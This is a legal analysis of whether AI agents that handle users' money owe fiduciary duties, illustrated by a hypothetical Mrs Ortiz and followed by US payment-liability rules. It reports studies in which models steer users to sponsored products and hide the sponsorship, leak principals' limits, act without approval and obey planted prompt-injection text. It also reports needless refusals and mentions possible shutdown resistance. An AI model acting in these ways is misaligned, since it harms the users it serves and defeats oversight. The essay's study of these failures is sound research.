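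Current terms are closest to the second model. Loyal Agents, the same Stanford project, examined the terms of four consumer AI products, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and classified all four as "implicit risk allocation". The survey found no clause in Anthropic's October 2025 terms expressly denying that the company is the user's agent or fiduciary. But under those terms, users are responsible for their inputs and actions, and the company provides the service "as is". Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

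Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that terms for business customers commonly limit the provider's liability to the previous 12 months' fees. If a court enforced the same limit against Mrs Ortiz, a consumer paying $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of her $18,000.

These terms don't necessarily settle whether the provider is her agent. Under the Restatement, a court looks for the elements of agency, whatever the parties call their relationship. A provider has arguably agreed to act for her if it advertises a "personal agent", accepts a standing instruction to look after her savings and uses its own servers to choose the account. It could answer that it only sold her access to software, and that terms making her responsible for the software's actions are evidence that it never agreed to anything more. Either argument could succeed. Her case would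 be weaker if the software ran on her own computer and the provider had no part in choosing the account.

### Firms that already owe the duties

A wealth manager or law firm owes its clients fiduciary duties whether it does the work by hand or with AI. If Mrs Ortiz paid a financial advice firm to manage her savings, and its software sent $18,000 to a partner that paid the firm an undisclosed commission, the firm would have a conflict of interest however the software chose that partner.

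The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) identifies a weakness in this arrangement. While AI only makes suggestions, a professional reviews them and exercises judgment for the client. Once AI places the trades itself, one adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts, which leaves 12 minutes for each in a working year of 2,000 hours. ZwillGen argues that human oversight then becomes a legal fiction, and that the professional's duty weakens as a result.

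That seems right about the individual adviser, but the firm's duty need not shrink when its staff stop reviewing accounts, because the firm chose the software and accepted the client. A firm may breach its duty of care by letting 10,000 accounts run without meaningful review. The developer that sells the software to the firm poses a harder problem. ZwillGen notes that the developer has no inherent fiduciary relationship with the firm's clients, although it may have designed the software with the preference that harms them.

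ERISA, the main US federal law on private pension plans, offers one model for treating an AI developer as a fiduciary. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary to the extent that it exercises discretionary control over a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even if it has no direct contract with each member of the plan. ZwillGen suggests that the developer of an AI system with power over other people's money could be a fiduciary on similar reasoning. The alternative is to treat the system as a product and expand the legal definition of a defect to include disloyal design. ZwillGen worries that product law is better at preventing injury than disloyalty, since a product can work exactly as its maker intended and still favour the maker.

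### Too many companies in control

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, a later version of the anonymous draft, makes the strongest objection to applying agency law. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. But a single AI agent may involve one company that trained the model, another that hosts it, a third that built the agent around it, and several more that supply its tools. Each of them affects what the agent does, and the user has no contract with most of them. She can't observe or change the training, hidden instructions and safety filters they use to control it.

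Outsiders can also redirect an AI agent by planting text in a document it reads. A seller can bribe a human agent but can't rewrite how the agent reasons.

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that lawsuits against the companies would fill the gap. The same harmful output could come from poor testing, a known risk that someone ignored or a deliberate trade-off, and without internal records a court may be unable to tell which. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs also fits badly, because it depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job, which courts judge partly by looking for personal motives or human failings. For example, drunkenness can fall within a sailor's employment and outside a truck driver's, and neither precedent helps much with software.

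These are good reasons not to treat the software as an agent. They are weaker reasons not to impose duties on the provider, because those duties don't require the software to be a person. A stockbroker may use one company's trading program and another's market data, but the client doesn't need a contract with either company, because the broker answers to her and can pursue its suppliers itself. Similarly, Mrs Ortiz could hold the provider to account without knowing who trained the model.

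Cheong and colleagues point out that absolute loyalty to the user would be dangerous, because an AI agent would have to ignore its provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to. But human agents don't owe absolute loyalty. The Restatement requires them to obey only lawful instructions, and they may agree in advance to do only certain kinds of work. So a provider can stop its software from sending money to known scams without betraying Mrs Ortiz.

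The difficulty of proving what went wrong is a better objection, since it also applies to the provider. Owens and Law, who want AI agents to meet the same fiduciary standards as human agents, reply that a company unable to ensure good faith has given a reason not to deploy its product. That goes too far for ordinary errors, because the duty of care has never required human agents to be perfect. The reply is much more convincing for commissions, because a provider knows which savings banks pay it, even if the model's workings are obscure, and can disclose or refuse those deals.

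But the provider may not know about every conflict. Suppose the developer trained the model to favour an affiliate's savings accounts and didn't tell the provider. The provider would have no disloyal motive and might have tested the software with reasonable care. Holding it liable would require a stricter rule than fiduciary law usually imposes. Cheong and colleagues suggest several, including strict liability for certain kinds of harm and presumptions against a company that controls the evidence. They also want statutes to divide duties among companies, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does for advisers, brokers and custodians. On the provider's responsibility, they are closer to the supporters of fiduciary duties than their title suggests.

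### Proposals for reform

*Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would address the hidden preference by classifying both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users as fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes areas. Both would have to act in the user's best interests within the task and without undisclosed conflicts. The brief calls on technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress to act. Forkast reports that it suggests starting with healthcare and finance, and raises the concern that only the largest firms could afford to comply. Starting with finance would cover Mrs Ortiz's savings, where a conflict is easy to define and expensive for the user.

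Others would hold companies responsible without making them fiduciaries. Cheong and colleagues mention a New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue providers whose chatbots did so. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics on whether a developer, deployer or user can escape liability by blaming the machine's autonomy. The white paper concludes that autonomy alone shouldn't create a gap in responsibility.

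In April 2025, members of the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform in Europe, adopted model rules for AI assistants that make consumer contracts (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of contract terms for businesses, which the institute had not approved as of the May version.

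Duties on providers would not help if an agent had no provider. Someone can download a model, run it on a rented computer and then die or disappear, leaving the software active. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this an "orphan AI agent" and proposes that no AI agent should be able to carry out significant transactions until it is registered to a legally responsible person. A bank could then reject an unregistered agent without working out whether it was honest. If the agent was registered, the bank would know whom to hold responsible, but not whether that person had promised to act in Mrs Ortiz's interests.

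## What each fiduciary duty would require of an AI system

If a court found that the provider of Mrs Ortiz's AI agent owed her an agent's duties, or the provider promised them in its contract, the company would perform those duties through software. Its engineers would therefore have to turn each duty into testable behaviour.

American law sets out the duties mainly in sections 8.01 to 8.12 of the Restatement, which cover agents in general, and section 114 of the model power of attorney statute, which covers anyone who accepts an appointment under a power of attorney. Section 114, as NCCUSL drafted it, contains three duties that the document cannot remove. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as it knows them, and otherwise serve her best interest. It must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave. The document can change or drop the other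 duties, including loyalty, care and record-keeping. It can also excuse the agent from liability for a breach, unless the agent acted dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to her interests.

Under section 117, an agent who breaks these rules must restore the principal's property to the value it would otherwise have had. In the example of the partner's savings account, that would mean restoring the $306 of interest the principal lost over a year. Ordinary agency law also lets a principal claim what a disloyal agent secretly gained, even if the principal lost nothing. If the partner had paid the provider a $90 commission, the principal could usually claim the $90.

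Early research tested whether models could recognise these duties. In 2023, John Nay reported that OpenAI's best model at the time was about 78% accurate on questions about fiduciary obligations. Recent studies test how models behave when their instructions, or the people they deal with, push them away from the user's interests.

### Loyalty

According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), the duty to act for the principal's benefit means the agent can't profit from deals it makes for her, help the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

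The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. But according to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, her consent counts only if it concerns a specific transaction, or a predictable type of transaction, and the agent has made proper disclosure. A clause under which the provider "may receive payments from partners" would probably fail this test. A notice that it receives 0.5% from three named banks whenever it opens an account for her is much more likely to pass.

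Section 114 of the Act is more lenient than the Restatement: an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest isn't liable merely because it also benefits. NCCUSL chose this rule because most agents under powers of attorney are relatives, who often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. That reason doesn't apply to a software company that takes commissions, although the wording would protect the company too. So if the partner's account paid the best rate, an undisclosed $90 commission could be a breach under the Restatement but create no liability under the Act.

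A tester can check for this kind of disloyalty by giving the software the same request twice and changing only who pays the provider. The software fails if its recommendation changes to favor whoever is paying.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour those airlines. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results. In more than half of the trials, eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much. On average, the models did this 64% of the time for customers whose details suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time for poorer ones.

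Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests usually helped, but it backfired with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that telling a model to "be loyal to the user" will work.

Like an airline's own booking agent, the assistant was working for the travel company, so it probably owed the customers no loyalty. The experiment still matters to Mrs Ortiz because it shows that a provider might need only a mild suggestion, in instructions she never sees, to make her own AI agent disloyal.

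*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Someone choosing a flight can ask for that table, but Mrs Ortiz isn't there when her software chooses a savings account. The provider could have the software build the table itself before every choice.

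The trick may not help when the sponsored product is harmful in itself. In another of the repeated experiments, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the sponsors were payday lenders. The ten downloadable models promoted these lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for keywords, which could wrongly include replies that warned against payday loans, but a hand check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%.

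Their first attempt at the flight experiment also shows how easily a loyalty test can go wrong. It produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The AI model grading the answers had used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, so the program recorded every answer as unclear.

Steering by a chatbot also changes what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an eBook from a set in which they had secretly marked a fifth as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine and 61.1% of the time with a chatbot that actively promoted those books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the steered readers weren't significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.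 That would be relevant to damages but would be no defence to a claim for disloyalty, because an agent who takes a secret commission breaches the duty of loyalty even if the purchase is good.

A provider may also be the seller of the product. If Mrs Ortiz's software moves her savings into an account that the software's provider runs, the provider is on both sides of the deal, which section 8.03 of the Restatement forbids without her consent. The test of changing who pays applies here too.

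Loyalty is hardest to test when the agent's provider competes with the user. For example, a bookshop might reorder its stock through an AI agent supplied by a company that also sells books. The agent handles data on the shop's discounts and bestsellers, which the company could use to undercut the shop. The rules on competition and confidential information forbid this, but the agent itself may have behaved perfectly, because the disloyal act takes place when somebody in another department opens the data. Only access controls and an audit of the company could show whether it had kept the duty.

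Confidentiality is easier to check when the software negotiates. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned several of the Restatement's duties into automatic checks on a log of a model's actions. In 1,764 scenarios, 17 publicly downloadable models handled refunds, deposits, bills and private sales for a simulated principal. They revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

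A leak like this can be expensive. Suppose Mrs Ortiz would accept $4,000 for her car and the buyer would pay up to $5,000. If the software reveals her limit to the buyer, she will probably get $4,000. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based program that negotiated well kept 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence to its messages revealing its limit, it kept nothing. The loss in a real negotiation would usually be smaller, because Liu's simulated opponent always exploited a leak and, as Liu accepts, current AI opponents often fail to.

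### Authority and obedience

Under section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and follow all lawful instructions. Mrs Ortiz can widen or narrow that authority, but under section 114 she can't agree in advance that the agent may ignore it.

Liu's tests show how to make this precise. The principal sets a range of deals the model may accept alone, a range it must ask about, and a limit it must never cross. For Mrs Ortiz, the software might pay bills of up to $500 and move up to $5,000 into an insured account in her name without asking. It would have to ask about larger transfers, and it could never send money to an uninsured lender. If she lowered a limit, the new figure would apply from then on. In 30% of the situations, Liu had the simulated principal tighten its limit partway through, to catch models that kept using the old one.

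The models made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. They reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. A careful rule-based program did so in 92%, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, so a user who sees only that the software got her a refund can't tell whether it acted properly. Liu ran the models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low and didn't test the leading companies' closed models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best products on sale.

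Vague instructions are harder to test because the tester has to decide what the principal meant. Under the Restatement's text, which Open Casebook reproduces, an agent that knows what the principal means by her words must follow that meaning. If it doesn't know, it must read them as a reasonable person in its position would. So if Mrs Ortiz told the software in March that she never wants anything to do with crypto, "where it earns more" does not cover the crypto lender offering 9%, even if a reasonable stranger would think it did. Software with a long memory would arguably have to meet a stricter standard than a new assistant, because it knows more about what she means.

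An agent sometimes has a duty to ask the principal what an instruction means, but Kolt notes that questions take up the principal's time and make the agent less useful. A workable rule would require the software to ask when two sensible readings of an instruction lead to different payments and the wrong one would be hard to undo. It should ask Mrs Ortiz before locking up her $18,000 for a year, but it needn't ask her to choose between two insured accounts with the same rate and free withdrawals.

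Software can also be too cautious. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a written contract listing its duties and a file listing its spending limits and approved sellers. He tested it in 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Seven automatic scorers checked particular duties, and a second AI model judged each response as a whole. The second model passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all seven business ones.

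All seven failures were unnecessary refusals. The model refused to estimate the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic or suggest a restaurant because it treated its list of approved sellers as a list of everything it was allowed to do. A human agent who did this would breach his duty to carry out the work. Greenwood concludes that strongly worded cautions need to come with examples of what the software should do.

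The study demonstrates a method on one small, old model, and an AI judge's scores vary between runs. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper that shares its name with the Stanford project, describes a larger set of 10,298 test cases, including bargaining and financial advice.

The duty to obey doesn't extend to unlawful instructions. In one of Greenwood's business scenarios, a customer wanted a refund on day 31. The company's policy allowed 30 days, but state law required 60. The model followed the law, as it did in the other two scenarios of this kind. According to Riedl and Desai, the training that makes models helpful and harmless will often lead them to refuse a user with criminal intentions, although such a user can look for a model without this training.

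An instruction is difficult to handle when only part of it is lawful. Suppose Mrs Ortiz tells the software to give her nephew $18,000 and leave the gift out of her application for Medicaid, the public programme that pays for much American nursing-home care. She is free to make the gift, though it may delay her eligibility. Hiding it from the programme is illegal and would expose her to a fraud claim. A good agent would warn her about the delay, make the gift if she still wanted to, and refuse to file the false application. Refusing to make the gift as well would be disobedient.

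### The developers' own instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text in a web page, a file or a tool's output has no authority by default. The model also shouldn't adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

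Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the "operators" that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat the instructions as information about the email, not as orders. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but shouldn't turn Claude against them. Claude should treat outsiders decently and shouldn't harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf.

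Both documents therefore agree with agency law that an outsider can't give the agent orders, but they differ from it about the user. If Mrs Ortiz were the principal in the legal sense, the provider could serve somebody else's interests only with her consent. Under the documents, she ranks below the companies that made the model and the product. That is fine when the provider bans payments to known scams. It is less reassuring when the provider tells the model to prefer a partner's savings account, because the model would have to decide whether costing her $306 a year amounts to working against her. She probably couldn't sue over that decision, since both documents guide the companies' models and neither is a contract with her.

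### Care and planted instructions

An agent must show the care, competence and diligence that agents ordinarily show in similar circumstances. If the principal chose the agent because it claimed special skill, that skill counts in judging its conduct, so a provider that advertises expert money management will face a higher standard. The agent isn't liable just because an investment falls in value. The principal can lower the standard of care or drop it, although under the model Act she can't excuse reckless indifference.

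Nobody yet knows how much care AI agents ordinarily take. A court could compare the software with a competent human assistant or with rival products on the same test. Comparing it with rival products is easier, but a careless product would pass if the whole industry were careless.

The hardest case under this duty is when planted text hijacks the AI system. In some of Liu's negotiations, the other side's message contained an instruction to reveal the principal's identity details or accept the offer. Depending on the model, the AI failed in 5% to 57% of these negotiations, meaning that it revealed the details or immediately accepted a deal that needed the principal's approval. Planted instructions were on average the most effective tactic Liu tried, although other tactics worked better on nine of the 17 models.

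Even the lowest rate may be too high for software that runs all year and controls somebody's savings. If a model obeyed 5% of planted instructions and met one a month, it would have about a 46% chance of obeying at least one within a year, assuming the attempts were independent. This figure doesn't estimate the risk to a user of Muse or Dots, because Liu's tests didn't involve bank transfers and commercial products may have extra defences.

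A provider that can't stop planted instructions from ever fooling the model can still limit the harm they do. It can block payments to new recipients until Mrs Ortiz confirms them by telephone, which text on a web page can't do. A tester can check this safeguard by planting instructions and counting the payments that leave the account. That count matters more to Mrs Ortiz than how often the model was fooled.

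A successful hijacking wouldn't prove a breach, since the duty is to take reasonable care and a criminal may invent an attack that no careful company had foreseen. But if the provider knew from its own tests that the model followed half of all planted instructions, and still let it send $18,000 to a stranger without checking, that could well be reckless indifference, which a clause in the power of attorney couldn't excuse.

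Section 114 also protects an agent who delegates work to somebody else, if the agent chose and monitored that person carefully. A provider that builds on another company's model might rely on this, but it would need to show that it tested the model before trusting it with money.

### Disclosure and records

Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if they are material to its duties or it knows that the principal would want them. The principal can agree to receive less. Under section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent needn't report transactions unless someone entitled to ask requests it. The agent then has 30 days to respond, or 60 if it explains the delay. But a principal who has agreed not to hear about conflicts of interest can't give informed consent to them, so the duty to disclose conflicts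 is the least suitable part to waive.

The basic requirement for an AI agent is to disclose any payment connected with a recommendation before the user acts on it. Wu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, where the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often raised a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They hid the price about 21% of the time, and the researchers found no false statements about the flights. The table gives the results for four of the strongest models in the study, whose makers have since released newer ones.

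| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Didn't reveal the sponsorship when raising an alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four models to recommend the sponsored flight and the most likely to leave the sponsorship undisclosed. It almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, so the omission did less harm than it might have. Loyalty and disclosure need separate tests, because a company that tested only how often models recommend the sponsored flight would choose the one with the worst disclosure record.

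Greenwood's results on conflicts of interest look better, but they rest on three scenarios, all of which the model passed. In one, the user wanted the best 65-inch television for under $1,500, and the response was expected to disclose any links between the software and the sellers. It didn't mention them explicitly, but the AI judge still passed it with a score of 0.5 out of 1. In an earlier run, the conflict scorer also recorded a pass in a scenario that gave it no evidence of a conflict to look for. Greenwood has since changed it to record "not applicable" in such cases.

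The hardest problem with disclosure is deciding what the software "knows". Kolt describes this, and whether AI agents accurately communicate what they know, as open scientific questions. For commissions, a court could avoid both questions by looking at the provider. The provider can give the software a current list of the banks that pay the provider and have the software show Mrs Ortiz the relevant entry. If the provider withholds the list, the software has nothing to disclose and the provider is at fault.

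Record-keeping should be the easiest duty for software. Section 114 requires a record of all receipts, payments and transactions unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, and the Restatement requires an agent to keep accounts and show them to the principal. A tester can compare the software's log with the bank statement to check that the log lists every payment once, with the payee, the amount and the instruction the software was following.

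Recording why the software chose one account over another is much harder. If nobody can be sure that a model describes its own reasoning accurately, a log entry explaining that it picked the partner's account "for its stability" proves very little. A better log would record the facts behind the choice, such as which accounts the software compared, their rates that day and what each bank paid the provider, so anyone could see that a 5% account was on the list.

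A log also helps only if someone reads it, and Mrs Ortiz may one day be unable to. Under section 114, a guardian, another fiduciary acting for her or an adult protection agency could then ask for the records. That would probably include her nephew, if he held a separate power of attorney.

### Kolt's doubts about the usual remedies

Principals have traditionally kept human agents honest by rewarding good work, watching what they do and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that all three methods work poorly on AI agents.

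Commissions and bonuses don't motivate software unless somebody builds it to seek money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says that a program built to pursue its own wealth would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Rewards also address the wrong fault in many cases, since a bonus may stop an employee from cutting corners but can't correct a model's misreading of a tax bill.

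AI agents are difficult to monitor because they may work faster than anyone can follow, on tasks whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards. People are also poor supervisors of systems built to outperform them. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it might share the first one's weaknesses, and users might trust the pair too much. Kolt adds that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent or punish them.

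Punishment is the least effective remedy, because a program has nothing to lose. The principal can dismiss it, but that could be expensive if a business depends on it, and some future systems may be able to resist being shut down. Giving software an interest in its own freedom, so that a court could threaten to take that freedom away, would make it more likely to resist.

The obvious reply is to aim the rewards and punishments at the provider, which does want money. Two of Kolt's footnotes point towards this answer. One notes that corporations pose a similar problem for punishment, and the other cites an argument that the makers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage. The law has long fined companies, and a provider that had to repay secret commissions would have a good reason to test its software before release.

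Kolt's point about monitoring is also weaker for payments than for most other work. Checking whether a transfer exceeds $5,000 or goes to a new payee doesn't require understanding the model, and a check that runs before the money leaves prevents the loss. But rules like these can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to write down. Liu tried an automatic guard of this kind on one model, and it did little to raise the share of negotiations that ended properly. Such a guard also wouldn't flag a transfer to an insured account in Mrs Ortiz's name that paid 3.3% instead of 5%.

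So Kolt's argument is strongest against relying on supervision to catch subtle disloyalty. Kolt still supports a duty of loyalty and suggests backing it up with, among other rules, a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to justify its actions in terms of the user's interests. If that rule applied to Mrs Ortiz's savings, the provider would have to explain why she was earning 3.3%, and she wouldn't have to prove that a commission had influenced the software.

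## Who bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

If Mrs Ortiz's AI agent sends $18,000 somewhere she didn't want it to go, the loss falls on her, her bank, the business that received the money or the agent's provider. In the United States, who bears it depends first on whether the money went by ordinary bank transfer, credit card or wire.

The rules about losses also affect whether a bank lets the payment through. A bank that has to refund thefts, and can't tell a thief's login from an AI agent's, has a reason to refuse both. If one in 1,000 payments of this size were a theft and the bank had to refund $17,950 for each theft, it would lose about $18 on average for each payment it allowed. If customers had to bear the losses, the bank would care much less who was logging in.

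### Bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses when somebody takes money from their accounts electronically. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau carries out the Act through Regulation E, which covers debit cards, payment apps and most online transfers by consumers. A transfer is unauthorised under the regulation if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If the bank disputes a consumer's claim that a transfer was unauthorised, it has to prove that the consumer authorised it.

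Under an exception in Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her "access device", meaning a card, a code or another means of getting into the account, such as an online banking password. Under the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave. She remains liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. So if Mrs Ortiz gives her nephew her password to pay the gas bill and he sends himself $18,000, Regulation E doesn't require the bank to refund any of it.

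The exception doesn't cover transfers made by thieves. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a consumer hasn't "furnished" her login if a fraudster tricked her into revealing it. A transfer is also unauthorised if a criminal makes it with a login stolen from a company she had shared it with. Her carelessness doesn't increase her share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

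Her share depends on how quickly she reports the theft. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, limits her loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has her card or password, and to $500 if she takes longer. Anything she owes above $50 must be for money the thief takes after those two days, and the bank must show that an earlier report would have stopped him. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Second Issue 2021* (2021), a Federal Reserve publication, gives the example of a man who notices on 1 January that his card is missing, loses $400 the next day and doesn't tell his bank until 30 April. He still owes only $50.

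Ignoring bank statements can cost far more. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after that until she reports it, if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented the loss. The bank must allow extra time for events such as a stay in hospital. An AI agent that reads and files Mrs Ortiz's statements could make her more likely to miss the deadline, because she may stop looking at them herself.

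### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

The exception applies when a consumer gives her password to a person. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits the term to humans and organisations, such as companies, and software is neither.

In 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, held a symposium on payments by AI agents. Its subsequent white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best". The association asks whether giving software access to an account counts as providing an access device, and what happens if the software exceeds its authority or a criminal takes control of it. Depending on the answers, customers might have to pay for costly mistakes, or banks might have to refund many more payments.

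Goodwin, a law firm with many financial technology clients, takes the opposite view in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. It considers the customer's position against her bank "largely settled". In its view, a customer who gives her login to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what that party does with it unless she has told the bank that she withdrew permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

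Goodwin is probably right about simple mistakes, although its note doesn't cover the definition of a person. If the AI agent runs on the provider's servers, a court could decide that Mrs Ortiz gave her password to the provider. The provider is a company, and therefore a person, so she would bear the $18,000 loss just as she would if her nephew had overspent.

Her lawyer could argue that she gave the password to software, which isn't a person, so the exception doesn't apply. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than Mrs Ortiz initiated it. If the software isn't a person, either she made the payment using a tool or the provider made it. To win, she would have to persuade the court that the provider made the payment but had never received the password. She would also have to show that she got no benefit, which is difficult if the money went into an account in her own name.

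Treating the software purely as her tool has the strange result that she may be unable to withdraw its permission to make payments. Suppose she tells the bank on Monday that the software may no longer make payments, and on Wednesday it sends $18,000. The bank has to refund the money if she gave the password to the provider, because her notice ended the exception. But if nobody else was involved, the rule about withdrawing permission doesn't apply and the payment still counts as hers. This is a good reason for courts to treat the provider as the recipient of the password, at least when the provider runs the software.

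The association's doubts are more serious when a criminal hijacks the software with planted text. One of the CFPB's examples of an unauthorised transfer is a fraudster who hacks a consumer's phone and takes money through her mobile wallet. A criminal who takes control of Mrs Ortiz's AI agent does something very similar. He is a person, he has no authority, and she never gave him the password.

The bank could reply that the provider's software made the payment using a password she had supplied, and that it merely exceeded its authority. As in agency law, her argument is stronger if the planted text was a command to pay the criminal than if it was a forged invoice.

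### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is authorised if the person using the card has "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the card company must prove that authority.

Someone who hands over her card usually leads shops to believe that the person holding it may use it. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, but the Consumer Bankers Association again considers the answer unclear. It cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder was paid $25 a month to let someone else use his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if someone other than that person had made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement. On that reasoning, a user who accepts a cash reward for linking her card to an AI agent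 might weaken her protection against unauthorised charges.

Cardholders can also dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to buy them. Suppose Mrs Ortiz's AI agent decides that money "earns more" in gold coins and charges $18,000 worth to her credit card. If she refuses the parcel, she has a reasonable chance of getting the charge reversed.

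Goodwin points out that the merchant bears the loss in practice when such a dispute succeeds. It expects some customers to claim that the seller failed to deliver when they just dislike what their software chose. Merchants with too many disputes can face penalties or lose their card-processing service. A coin dealer therefore has its own reason to refuse orders from AI agents, even if the card company is willing to pay.

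Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover promise cardholders that they won't lose anything to unauthorised transactions. This covers the $50 a cardholder could otherwise lose after a theft, but the parties can still disagree about whether a payment was unauthorised. American Express also promises to cover errors by registered AI agents. This helps most when the software makes a mistake and no criminal is involved, which is where federal law offers the least protection.

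### Wires and business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, governs wires and commercial payments. A bank and its customer can agree in advance on how the bank will check that an order is genuine. If this security procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

For example, Citi makes a wire transfer after someone signs on with the customer's online credentials and any additional password or code Citi requires. Either an AI agent or a thief who has these can satisfy the procedure.

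Under Section 4A-203, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come, directly or indirectly, from someone she had entrusted with her payments or someone who got the necessary information from a source she controlled. It doesn't matter whether she was careless. Mrs Ortiz should therefore get her $18,000 back if a thief stole her password from the bank, but probably not if he found it in her kitchen drawer.

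A theft from the provider's servers falls in between. She has no practical control over the servers, but she trusted the provider to make payments, and the bank could argue that the thief's order came indirectly through the provider.

Goodwin states the traditional view that Article 4A governs all wires, including those sent by consumers, but lawyers contest it. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let the state's attorney general pursue a claim against Citibank on the theory that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers part of a wire that a consumer orders online. If that theory prevailed, Mrs Ortiz's protection for a wire would be much closer to her protection for an ordinary transfer.

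### What the banks' new terms can change

Several banks have tried to settle these questions by contract. Under its new terms, Wells Fargo treats an AI tool's requests as the customer's own and accepts no duty to monitor AI agents, which customers use "at your own risk", the National Law Review reports. According to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, the customer is responsible even when the AI agent exceeds its instructions. The customer must also withdraw the agent's permission in time and keep proof of having done so, to show the bank if it asks. A bank spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see them do it.

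JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* hold users responsible for errors that result from an AI agent's "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions", and also if the agent exceeds the authority they gave it. From January 2027, the bank's digital services agreement will treat customers who give an AI agent access as having authorised everything it does.

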